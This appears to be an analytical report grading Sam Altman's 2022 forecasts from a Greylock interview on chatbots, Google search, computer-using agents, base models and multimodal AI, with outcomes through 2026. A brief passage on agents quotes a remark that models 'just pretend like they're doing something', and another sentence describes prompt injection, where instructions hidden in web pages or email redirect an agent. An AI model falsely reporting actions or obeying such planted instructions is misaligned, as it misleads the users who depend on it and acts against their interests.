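# Sam Altman's 2022 forecasts in Greylock's "AI for the Next Era" interview, and how they turned out

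## What Altman said in August 2022, and how to grade it

"AI for the Next Era" is a 37-minute interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. They spoke in August 2022 at Intelligent Future, a Greylock summit on AI, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman forecast chatbots that work, a serious challenge to Google search, software agents that operate computers, models that handle every kind of data, and AI that adds to scientific knowledge.

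Greylock released the podcast, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), on 13 September and posted the video on 21 September. It rebroadcast the episode after ChatGPT's release, introducing OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT and giving August 2022 as the month of recording. Many listeners therefore first heard Altman forecast a working chatbot after they had used one. Search Engine Journal's *GPT-4 Is Coming*, an article from early 2023, mistakenly dated the interview itself to 13 September. The difference of a few weeks matters for working out what OpenAI already knew when Altman spoke.

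In August 2022 the public knew OpenAI for GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next), and for DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Programmers also had Copilot, a code-writing assistant from Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee. Hoffman opened by asking how a start-up could build a distinctive business on a model that anybody can rent. Most of the famous forecasts come from Altman's answer, which partly explains why so many of them are about companies and products.

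### The forecasts

The wording below comes from Greylock's transcript of *AI for the Next Era*, which Hoffman introduced. The rows on data in one model and on continual learning instead use passages that Search Engine Journal quoted. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. A natively multimodal model learns them all in a single network instead of joining separate models together. Continual learning is a model's ability to keep improving from use after its training has ended. A base model is a large, expensive general model that other companies adapt or build on.

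| Subject | Altman's words | Date he attached |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | "there will be a serious challenge to Google for the first time" | "in the coming years" |
| Chatbots | "a human level chatbot interface that actually works this time around" | None, but "Now it can work" |
| Medical and education services through chatbots | "these are going to be very large companies" | None |
| Computer-using agents | "the computer just does it for you" | None |
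| Multimodal models | "we'll get multimodal models" | "in not that much longer" |
| Natively multimodal models | "every modality you have in one model" | None |
| Continual learning | "we will have models that continuously learn" | None |
| New knowledge | Doubters wrongly think AI will not "add to the sum total of human scientific knowledge" | None |
| Output of engineers and scientists | "so we can be twice as productive" | "happening now" |
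| AI as a platform for new companies | "one of the genuine new technological platforms" | None |
| Number of base models | "a small handful of fundamental large models" | None |
| Start-ups that train their own models | "I don't think that's going to keep going" | None |
| Start-ups that tune other companies' models | "will create a lot of enduring value" | None |

Some of these forecasts were already partly true when Altman spoke. He said "people are doing amazing work" on agents, and pointed to DALL-E and Copilot as early examples of people stating what they want in ordinary language and refining the result. His forecast was that this way of using computers would become "a massive trend" and that very large businesses would be built on it.

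On science, he told Hoffman that specialised systems such as AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins) and tools that make every researcher faster were already under way, and that something bigger would follow. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a machine-made summary of the recording, says this would be an AI scientist that can improve itself. The summary is a fair guide to the subjects covered but a poor guide to Altman's wording. It also lists several forecasts that got much less attention. Within five years, people would stop doing prompt engineering, which means wording a request so that a model responds well. The marginal costs of intelligence and energy would fall quickly towards zero. AI in the life sciences would produce companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, though Altman conceded that current models had made little difference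 in that field. Tools for artists would, for the time being, mostly help them rather than replace them.

Altman's forecast that prompt engineering would end within five years has the clearest deadline in the interview. Analytics India Magazine repeated the forecast in 2023 without mentioning where he had made it.

### What the retellings added

Later accounts tend to make Altman sound more exact than he was. In one common version, he promises "reliable" multimodal models "within a few years". Neither phrase appears in Greylock's text of his answer or in the passages that Search Engine Journal quoted. He said "in not that much longer", which is vaguer but arguably bolder, since it suggests well under several years. "Reliable" would have made the forecast much harder to meet, because a model can accept a photograph and still misread it.

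The "few years" probably came from paraphrase. getAbstract's commercial summary, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, says Altman predicted that AI in general would set off advances in all major industries "within a few years". 21CTO's *Sam Altman & Reid Hoffman on AI's Future* changed "in the coming years", his phrase about Google, to "in a few years". Search Engine Journal reported that Altman called multimodal AI a certainty, but he said "I think we will get true multimodal models working".

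One forecast is too doubtfully attributed to keep. 21CTO reports Altman saying that within five years the field would probably stop using transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all its successors. Video Highlight's summary of the same part of the conversation includes only a general remark that looking for new designs is important. 21CTO's version also lists ChatGPT among the products that prove the point, but ChatGPT did not exist in August 2022, so the article clearly mixes later material into the interview. A hope for a better design could easily have been rewritten as a prediction.

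### What OpenAI already knew

When Hoffman asked where such strong predictions came from, Altman said, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, that OpenAI liked to predict where it understood the scaling laws or had "already done the research". Scaling laws are regular patterns in how a model's errors fall as its builders increase its size, data and computing power. If they hold, a laboratory can train small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how a much larger model will perform before paying to train it.

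OpenAI had just done this. The GPT-4 technical report (March 2023) describes predicting some of GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. The accompanying system card, which covers the model's risks and safety testing, dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, the month of the interview. Greylock gives no day for the recording, so Altman may have spoken shortly before or after training ended, but the difference is small because he had either the finished model or a nearly finished one.

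Some of the forecasts are less impressive given what OpenAI had already built or was building. GPT-4 could take images as input, and OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4V system card (September 2023) that training finished in 2022, without naming a month. Altman's forecast of multimodal models "in not that much longer" was therefore close to a product announcement. The chatbot forecast had a similar basis. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* records him wondering, in a January 2023 conversation with the journalist Connie Loizos, why ChatGPT had surprised people when OpenAI had already had the model for it in its API.

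Altman's private knowledge helped him much less with other forecasts. He could not tell from a finished GPT-4 whether people would leave Google, whether start-ups would keep raising money to train their own models, or whether a language model would ever discover anything. Those outcomes depended on what customers and investors would do, and on research that nobody had done yet.

Others at Greylock made similar forecasts. In *The Intelligent Future*, a Greylock podcast that introduced the summit, Hoffman's fellow partner Saam Motamedi expected people to run their computers by talking to them. In his example, a user asks for help with a birthday present for their mother, picks from three suggestions and leaves the model to order it and send a card. He also expected models to carry out tasks inside business software. Hoffman talked about a tool that doubles what an engineer can do, the same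 factor Altman used. The forecasts about agents and productivity were therefore fairly ordinary among AI investors in 2022, but Altman picked his forecast about new knowledge as the one that would most surprise the experts.

### The interests of the two speakers

Altman was selling access to models, and much of what he told the summit was in effect advice to become a customer. A start-up that believed him when he said there would be a "small handful" of base models, and that it had poor prospects of training its own, would rent one from OpenAI or one of a few rivals. He also had a reason to appeal to investors. Search Engine Journal reported that by early 2023 Microsoft had put $3 billion into OpenAI and was discussing another $10 billion, while other investors were negotiating at a valuation of up to $29 billion. OpenAI had little revenue at the time, so its valuation depended on the kind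 of future Altman had described.

Hoffman also had a stake in the industry he was asking about. Every's *How to Prepare for AGI According to Reid Hoffman* (2025) introduces him as an early member of OpenAI's board. He was still on it when he interviewed Altman, and left in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his AI investments. He also sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and decided to leave only in 2026, as he explained in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. Prof G Media's *The Case for AI Optimism* names him as a co-founder of Inflection, an AI company that started in 2022. As a venture capital firm, Greylock would welcome talk of an "explosion of new companies," and it had money in Inflection, in Adept, which was building agents, and in Snorkel, Cresta and other AI firms.

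The forecast in the interview that was least convenient for the people in the room was Altman's doubt that start-ups training their own models would last. Two of his host's investments, Inflection and Adept, had set out to do exactly that (their leaders left for Microsoft and Amazon, respectively, in 2024). Altman did have a commercial reason to express this doubt, since both companies were possible competitors.

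Altman's forecasts are also harder to grade because he ran OpenAI and could make some of them come true by releasing a product, which an outside forecaster could not do. That seems to lower the credit he deserves for foresight. It also seems to have made his forecasts more useful to others, since few people were better placed to tell a reader in 2022 what was coming.

### The grading method

This report grades each forecast as met, partly met, not met or not yet due, based on the facts on 31 December 2025. The grading window opens on 1 January 2023. ChatGPT came out a month earlier, but that doesn't count against the chatbot forecast, because the test is whether chatbots worked in use over the following three years. Any company's product counts. "Not met" means the predicted event had not happened by the end of 2025, so an undated forecast with this grade is not necessarily wrong. "Not yet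 due" means the forecast's own deadline falls after 2025. The report covers events of 2026, but they don't affect the grades.

Difficulty is a separate judgement of how surprising the forecast was in August 2022, given what the public knew and what OpenAI knew privately. Without this judgement, Altman would get as much credit for predicting a multimodal model that OpenAI had trained or nearly trained as for a correct forecast about new science.

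Even so, the wording makes it easy to grade the forecasts highly. Altman told Hoffman that somebody was about to go after Google's search business and might succeed, and that Google might build the new product itself. If a newcomer takes a tenth of Google's searches, the forecast looks right. If the newcomer attracts a huge audience while Google's revenue keeps rising, that is still arguably a serious challenge. If Google puts a language model on its own results page, Altman allowed for that too. The forecast could fail only if nobody made a serious attempt, and "the coming years" has no end date.

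The missing deadline makes the forecast much easier to get right. Suppose an event has a 15 per cent chance of happening each year. Its chance of happening within three years is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. Within ten years it is 80 per cent, and within twenty it is 96 per cent. A forecaster who names no date will usually turn out right about such an event without any special knowledge.

Altman also said only "I would guess", which could mean a probability of 55 per cent or 95. Without a stated probability, forecasting researchers cannot apply the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Altman had given a 40 per cent chance that Google's share of worldwide searches would fall below 85 per cent by the end of 2025, his forecast would score 0.36 if the share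 fell that far and 0.16 if it did not. Over many such forecasts, the average score would show whether his confidence was justified.

Some of Altman's forecasts are too open-ended to grade. He expected the costs of intelligence and energy to fall towards zero, but he gave no rate or date, and the fall may go on for decades. He also gave no date for the rise of giant life-science companies, or for his expectation that the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds then in fashion, would have to find its place within AI. He predicted economic upheaval, with disputes over wealth, access to AI and control of it, in answer to a question about the next twenty to thirty years. He also thought that people would go on wanting company, status, families and new things to make, which 21CTO presents as a forecast for millennia. He did give a date for the end of prompt engineering, August 2027, so that forecast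 is not yet due.

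## Language interfaces: chatbots, search and agents that use computers

### A chatbot that works

Altman's forecast of a "human level chatbot interface that actually works this time around" has come true. "This time around" referred to the chatbots of the mid-2010s, which Facebook and others promoted for shopping and customer service. Most followed a script and failed as soon as a customer strayed from it. Altman told Hoffman that they had simply come too early.

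GPT-3 could not do the job either, because it had only learned to continue text. If a user typed "What is the capital of France?", it might add four more quiz questions, since quizzes are common on the web. Altman said in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025) that the model was "terrible at chat", but that people loved talking to it in the Playground, OpenAI's test page for developers.

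OpenAI's main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it described in a March 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fitted the rankings. OpenAI modelled the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A scores two points higher. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the model trained by imitation. Without that penalty, the model can produce strange text that happens to score well.

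Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. For ChatGPT, trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI later reported weekly users, with 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. It aimed for a billion by the end of 2025 but missed, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). It passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The latest figure, from December 2026, is over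 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

Altman's phrase "human level" describes chatbots' conversation better than the content of their answers. In early 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a chatbot side by side and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a character, people picked it 73 per cent of the time. Later that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers that four leading chatbots gave about the news. Even so, hundreds of millions of people returned to chatbots every week, which is a fair test of Altman's phrase "actually works".

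It is less clear that Altman foresaw ChatGPT itself. He told Connie Loizos in January 2023 that developers had had the model behind it for "10 months or something" before the launch. OpenAI had kept urging them to build a chat product, he said, but "people wouldn't quite do it". The Greylock summit fell in the middle of those ten months, and founders made up much of the audience, so when Altman said "Now it can work", he was partly asking somebody else to build the product.

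Developers had reasons to hold back. OpenAI's early rules restricted open-ended chatbots, and in 2021 it cut off Project December, a chatbot that the game designer Jason Rohrer had built on GPT-3. Outsiders also could not run the human-feedback stage of training themselves.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman says OpenAI had discussed a chatbot before it sold access to GPT-3 and originally meant to launch one with GPT-4. Most of his colleagues doubted that a version built on the older GPT-3.5 would impress anyone, but he thought it would do well and had it released before the holidays. He agreed that nobody at OpenAI had expected the company to become "one of the giant consumer companies". He told Loizos that he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated" about the public's reaction.

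Altman foresaw this category of product and was right that people would want to use these models through dialogue, but he did not foresee the scale. The forecast was easy for someone with access to OpenAI's models and moderately difficult for the public, which had seen mixed signs that summer. In June, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed publicly that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In August, Meta released BlenderBot 3, which soon became known for insulting Meta's chief executive.

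### The end of prompt engineering

Altman's forecast about prompt engineering is not due until August 2027, and it was more careful than the usual retelling suggests. According to the machine-made summary of Greylock's video, he allowed that some prompt engineering might survive in image generation. He hoped skill would come to depend on the quality of a person's ideas rather than on knowing which magic word to add to the end of a request.

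Prompt engineering has already come and gone as an occupation. People Matters reports that searches for the role on the job site Indeed rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell to between 20 and 30 per million. The title was obsolete by May 2025, but only because employers had come to expect the skill of everybody, according to *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025).

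The practice itself has persisted. In the same month, Altman told Sequoia Capital's audience that young people had "fairly complex prompts" memorized or saved in a file to paste into ChatGPT. Developers now also talk of context engineering, which means choosing the documents, tools and standing instructions that a model receives along with the request. Long, careful instructions matter more than they did in 2022, though special phrases matter much less. The forecast will probably come true if it meant that such tricks would stop mattering, but probably not if it meant that people would no longer need to word their requests carefully.

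### A serious challenge to Google

Microsoft made the first direct attempt to challenge Google in February 2023, when it put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Altman talked up the threat to Google in an interview at the time, but Bing's share of searches stayed in the low single figures. ChatGPT put more pressure on Google, although OpenAI had not designed it as a search engine and only added a full web search feature in October 2024. When Stratechery's interviewer asked Altman whether he had known that OpenAI would be the one to disrupt Google, he answered, "I think I had some hope for that".

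In May 2025 Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen in April for the first time in 22 years. He attributed this to people using AI. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7 per cent that day.

Cue's employer, Apple, had a financial stake in the case. Google had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, and Apple wanted the court to allow such payments to continue. Evidence that Google faced strong new rivals would weaken the case for restricting it. Google replied that its total number of searches was still growing, including searches from Apple devices. Cue's statement and Google's can both be true, since people with iPhones also search in Google's own apps.

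Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling on remedies is better evidence, because he had no commercial stake and had heard weeks of testimony. A year earlier, he had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. He now barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He said that generative AI had changed the course of the case and that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except possibly Microsoft. This new competition influenced his remedies, though he also found that chatbots had not yet replaced search engines.

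Google's accounts show little damage. Its search advertising revenue grew 38 per cent, from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025, and in the last quarter of 2025 it was 17 per cent higher than a year before. Google also put its own language models on the results page. AI Overviews, the written summaries above the links, had two billion monthly users by July 2025.

In mid-2025, people still used ChatGPT much less than Google to look things up. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Harvard counted about 2.6 billion messages a day and classed roughly 24 per cent of them, or some 620 million, as seeking information. Google reported more than five trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, so ChatGPT's information-seeking messages equalled between 4 and 5 per cent of Google's search volume. The comparison is rough, since one conversation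 may replace several searches.

Altman allowed that Google might build the new product itself, so his forecast isn't wrong just because Google kept its customers and revenue. But he also predicted a serious challenge, and a company that improves its own product without outside pressure isn't facing one. The grade therefore depends on whether rivals pushed Google into acting, and they did. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and the company then rebuilt its highly profitable search page around a technology it had been slow to release.

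Altman's forecast came true as he worded it. If he had predicted that Google's search revenue would fall by the end of 2025, he would have been wrong. The forecast was moderately difficult. He knew how good the next model was, but nobody knew whether people would change a twenty-year-old habit, and Bing's failure shows that a strong model was not enough.

ChatGPT's challenge to Google grew in 2026. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer product, put its volume of "search-like queries" at about a fifth of Google's search volume. A Chinese report on the figure, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), says Fry counts queries that trigger a web search and excludes requests to define a term or explain a simple task. It compares his figure with the 3 per cent of the search market that Microsoft's chief executive claimed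 for Bing in 2023, after the company had been trying for more than a decade.

Fry did not give a source for Google's total, and OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Ehsan (2026) argues in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* that Alphabet's earnings also complicate the comparison. OpenAI had a reason to want a large number, since it may list on the stock market early in 2027. It also probably still gets many of its search results from Bing, alongside its own index, according to 凤凰网. But it now sells advertisements in ChatGPT, so it competes with Google for income as well as users.

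### Agents that use computers

A computer-using agent works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's goal and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs one action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or that it needs the user's help.

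Small error rates compound quickly in such a loop. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task only 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it will finish about 61 per cent of the time. A model can therefore perform impressively in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to book a holiday.

At the Greylock summit, David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, said that models asked to do something in the real world "just pretend like they're doing something" because they have no proper sense of what an action is (Motamedi 2022, *Words into Action*). His company planned to train a model on the actions that people take on their computers, so the idea was already present at the summit when Altman forecast that "the computer just does it for you".

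The standard test for agents that use computers is OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in ordinary software, such as changing a spreadsheet or a browser setting, and a script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks completed about 72 per cent of them. The best model tested completed 12 per cent, and only with a text description of the screen.

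| Date | System | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, the best in the original paper | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with extra steps | 22.0% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| December 2025 | Simular's Agent S3 | 72.6% |
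| March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |

The scores from September 2025 onwards come from a corrected version of the test, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Agent S3 reached the students' level by making several attempts at each task and choosing the best. Few customers would want an agent to make repeated attempts at a task involving their bank account. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that an agent could do about 15 per cent of the tasks by typing commands instead of using the graphical interface, and that about a tenth of the tasks contained serious errors. Agents have improved, but a score of 72 per cent does not mean that one can replace an office worker.

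Companies were correspondingly cautious with the agents they released in 2025. OpenAI released Operator in January, at first only to US subscribers paying $200 a month, and it handed control back to the user for logins and payments. ChatGPT agent followed in July, limited to 40 requests a month on the $20 plan. In December OpenAI conceded that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. By then, agents had become a big business mainly in programming, where they edit files and run commands instead of clicking.

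The forecast has partly come true. By the end of 2025 anyone could buy the technology, but few people outside programming let it operate their computers. Altman also predicted "a massive trend", with very large businesses using this as the interface. The forecast was moderately difficult, because the idea was common among AI investors but the engineering was hard. Adept had the right goal in 2022 but did not last long enough to reach it.

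Agents advanced quickly in 2026. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20 subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). They browse the web, send email and buy things through the user's connected accounts, which covers the birthday present that Motamedi imagined in 2022. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, sets a harder test by giving agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the start. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index does not require agents to use a mouse and keyboard, so it measures the "does it for you" half of Altman's phrase better than the half about the interface.

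### A few base models and the companies built on them

Altman expected only "a small handful" of base models and doubted start-ups that trained their own. His reasons, according to the summary of Greylock's video, were that base models were becoming too complex and expensive and that the world did not make enough chips. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who shared the stage with Luan, gave similar advice. In Motamedi's transcript, Liang tells founders that training a model with 500 billion parameters should be the last thing on their minds before they know what they are building.

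Two companies fared much as Altman expected. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired two of its three founders (Hoffman was the third) and most of its staff. Adept lost Luan and much of his team to Amazon in June 2024, and said that continuing to train its own models would have required raising much more money.

Four others kept going. Investors valued Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, at $183 billion by September 2025. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and raised billions for it. These two arguably joined the handful Altman predicted, though he had told Hoffman that he was sceptical of "all of the startups" training their own models. Mistral and DeepSeek are harder to reconcile with the forecast. Mistral, a French company, began in 2023 with far less money than OpenAI and reached a valuation of €11.7 billion in 2025. DeepSeek,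 which a Chinese hedge fund set up in 2023, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding research, salaries and earlier experiments. In January 2025 its chatbot overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app chart.

By the end of 2025, at least nine companies, including Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot, were making base models that others built on. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 per cent of what businesses paid for access to language models that year, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

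The companies in Altman's "middle layer", which build on another company's model, had mixed results. Luan named Jasper, which sold marketing copy written with GPT-3, as an early success, and copywriting was the only business Altman could later remember GPT-3 supporting. But ChatGPT offered much the same service for free, and Jasper was laying off staff by July 2023. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, did better, and investors valued it at $8 billion in December 2025. It had worked with OpenAI on a custom model for case law, much as Altman had described, but later added general models from Anthropic and Google. Its advantage seems to come more from knowing how law firms work than from having a private version of a model.

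These forecasts were partly right. Altman was right about the cost of training and about the money to be made by building on other companies' models, but wrong that start-ups would stop training their own. The forecasts were moderately difficult to make, since his advice was common in 2022 but its success depended on how much investors would risk.

His forecast that chatbots offering medical and educational services would produce "very large companies" also partly came true. OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical journals, reached a valuation of $6 billion in October 2025. No new education company came close to that valuation, largely because students could ask ChatGPT directly.

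### Altman's admission in 2026

In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had misjudged how fast these changes would come. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way because, he said, "the economy just has so much inertia."

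Altman said that he, too, had been slow to change his habits. In a summary of the same conversation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), he admits that he still copies and pastes by hand and handles his email the old way, although OpenAI's own agent could change how he does both. He blamed the products, because he thought all the technical parts existed but nobody had yet designed the equivalent of the iPhone, which would make it seem impossible to go back to the old way of working. He also said the inertia was good because it made the change smoother.

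Altman gave no dates for these forecasts in 2022. If he had told Hoffman that software companies would be in trouble within a year of the next model, that forecast would have been wrong.

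## Models that handle text, images and sound, and models that keep learning

Altman forecast that multimodal models would arrive soon and that a single model would come to handle every kind of data. He did not promise that they would be reliable, though some retellings say he did. Reliability is still worth testing, because misreading pictures makes a model much less useful.

The first forecast came true within seven months. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as a model that takes in images and text and produces text (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI first gave image input only to Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, and added it to ChatGPT that autumn. In a 2024 talk published by AI Engineer, an OpenAI speaker said GPT-4 Turbo was the first version to bring vision "into the same model", although OpenAI had already called GPT-4 multimodal.

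This forecast was easy to make because OpenAI was finishing GPT-4's training when Altman spoke, and DeepMind had already shown the public Flamingo, an April 2022 model that answered questions about pictures and short videos.

### Three models in a chain, or one network

The second forecast depends on how a model handles several kinds of data, and speech is the clearest example. Until May 2024, ChatGPT's Voice Mode was a chain of three models. The first turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The delays add up because each model waits for the one before it. If the first and last models were the same in both versions, the extra 2.6 seconds came from GPT-4 being slower.

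The chain also loses information. The transcript of "fine, do what you like" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. The language model receives no information about tone of voice, background noise or which of several people is speaking, and it cannot produce laughter or singing in reply.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, replaced the chain with one network trained on text, images and sound together. OpenAI has not published the full design, but in such models, software generally cuts the input into small pieces, such as part of a word, a patch of a picture or a fraction of a second of sound, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The network processes all the lists in one sequence and produces its output piece by piece. A decoder then turns the sound pieces into audible speech. This process can preserve tone of voice because no step converts the speech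 to text first.

GPT-4o responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about 17 times faster than the chain with GPT-4 and close to the speed of human conversation. But a single network is harder to control, because it can produce many of the voices it has learned from, while the last model in a chain can be limited to one. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in testing when the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added a separate program that checks the model's voice and ends the conversation if it changes. OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing in the first limited release, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

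Later voice models gave back some of the speed:

| System | Design | Delay before a spoken reply |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Mode with GPT-4, before May 2024 | Three models in a chain | 5.4 seconds |
| Voice Mode with GPT-3.5, before May 2024 | Three models in a chain | 2.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One network | 0.32 seconds |
| GPT-Realtime-2, 2026 | Speech-to-speech model that can reason first | 1.12 to 2.33 seconds |
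| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, September 2026 | One part composes while another speaks | 0.98 to 1.35 seconds |

DeepLearning.AI, which publishes *The Batch*, reports the figures for GPT-Realtime-2 in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The model's delay rises with the amount of reasoning a developer requests. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) gives the figures for Alibaba's model and times the first sound from the moment the user's software submits the input. Companies measure delay differently, so small gaps in the table mean little. But a model that reasons before it speaks clearly loses much of the speed that GPT-4o gained.

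OpenAI responded by dividing the work again. GPT-Live, released on 8 July 2026 according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, listens and speaks at the same time and sends harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background. It doesn't use a small extra model to guess when the user has finished speaking. Earlier systems needed one, as *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains. If that model guessed too early, it cut people off, and if it guessed too late, the reply felt slow.

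Some developers still prefer the chain. How It Ships' *Agent in the middle* describes a team that rejected GPT-Live because using it would have meant rebuilding their assistant's tools, memory and approval steps inside OpenAI's system. The team also objected that they could not send a hard question to a stronger model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, developers can pass the reasoning to GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, which addresses the second objection.

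### Every kind of data in one model

Google was the first of the large companies to advertise a natively multimodal model. It trained Gemini 1.0, released in December 2023, on text, images, sound and video together from the start. Google used still pictures and typed prompts to make its best-known demonstration of Gemini, although the demonstration seemed to show the model chatting aloud about a live video.

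When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it described a model that could produce text, sound and images, but released only the text output that day. By the end of June 2024, outside testers had a version that produced images, and the public got one in March 2025. Until then, ChatGPT made images by sending a written description to DALL-E 3, a separate model, so it lost detail much as the voice chain did.

Even a single model can reach customers as separate versions, each with only some of its abilities. *OmniVox* (2025), a study of how well models recognise emotion in speech, notes that developers had to send audio to a special version of GPT-4o because the standard one did not accept it. The special version handled sound and text but not images.

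Video was the main gap. At the end of 2025 the leading systems divided the work like this:

| System | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text, images, sound, video | Text, images, sound |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 models | Text, images, sound, video | Text, with images and speech from special versions |
| OpenAI's Sora 2 | Mainly text and images | Video with sound |
| Google's Veo 3 | Mainly text and images | Video with sound |

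No leading model could both take in and produce text, images, sound and video. NExT-GPT, a prototype built at the National University of Singapore in 2023, could, but it joined a language model to separate systems for reading and generating each kind of data. That made it closer to the older voice systems, which chained separate models together, than to what Altman described.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that video had stayed separate because the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree", while ChatGPT's speech and image generation both grew out of the GPT design. OpenAI did not have enough computing power to pursue both branches, so it gave up video generation as a product and kept the Sora research for robotics.

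Google took the opposite approach with Gemini Omni, which it announced at its developer conference in May 2026, as eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026) reported. The model takes in text, images, sound and video, though at first the only sound it accepted was a voice. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google promised that the model would "create anything from any input", but the first version made only video, with image and audio output to follow "in time". By November, Omni could generate and edit 15-second clips, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* still describes the model as "starting with video", and the company lists other models for images, sound and cinematic video.

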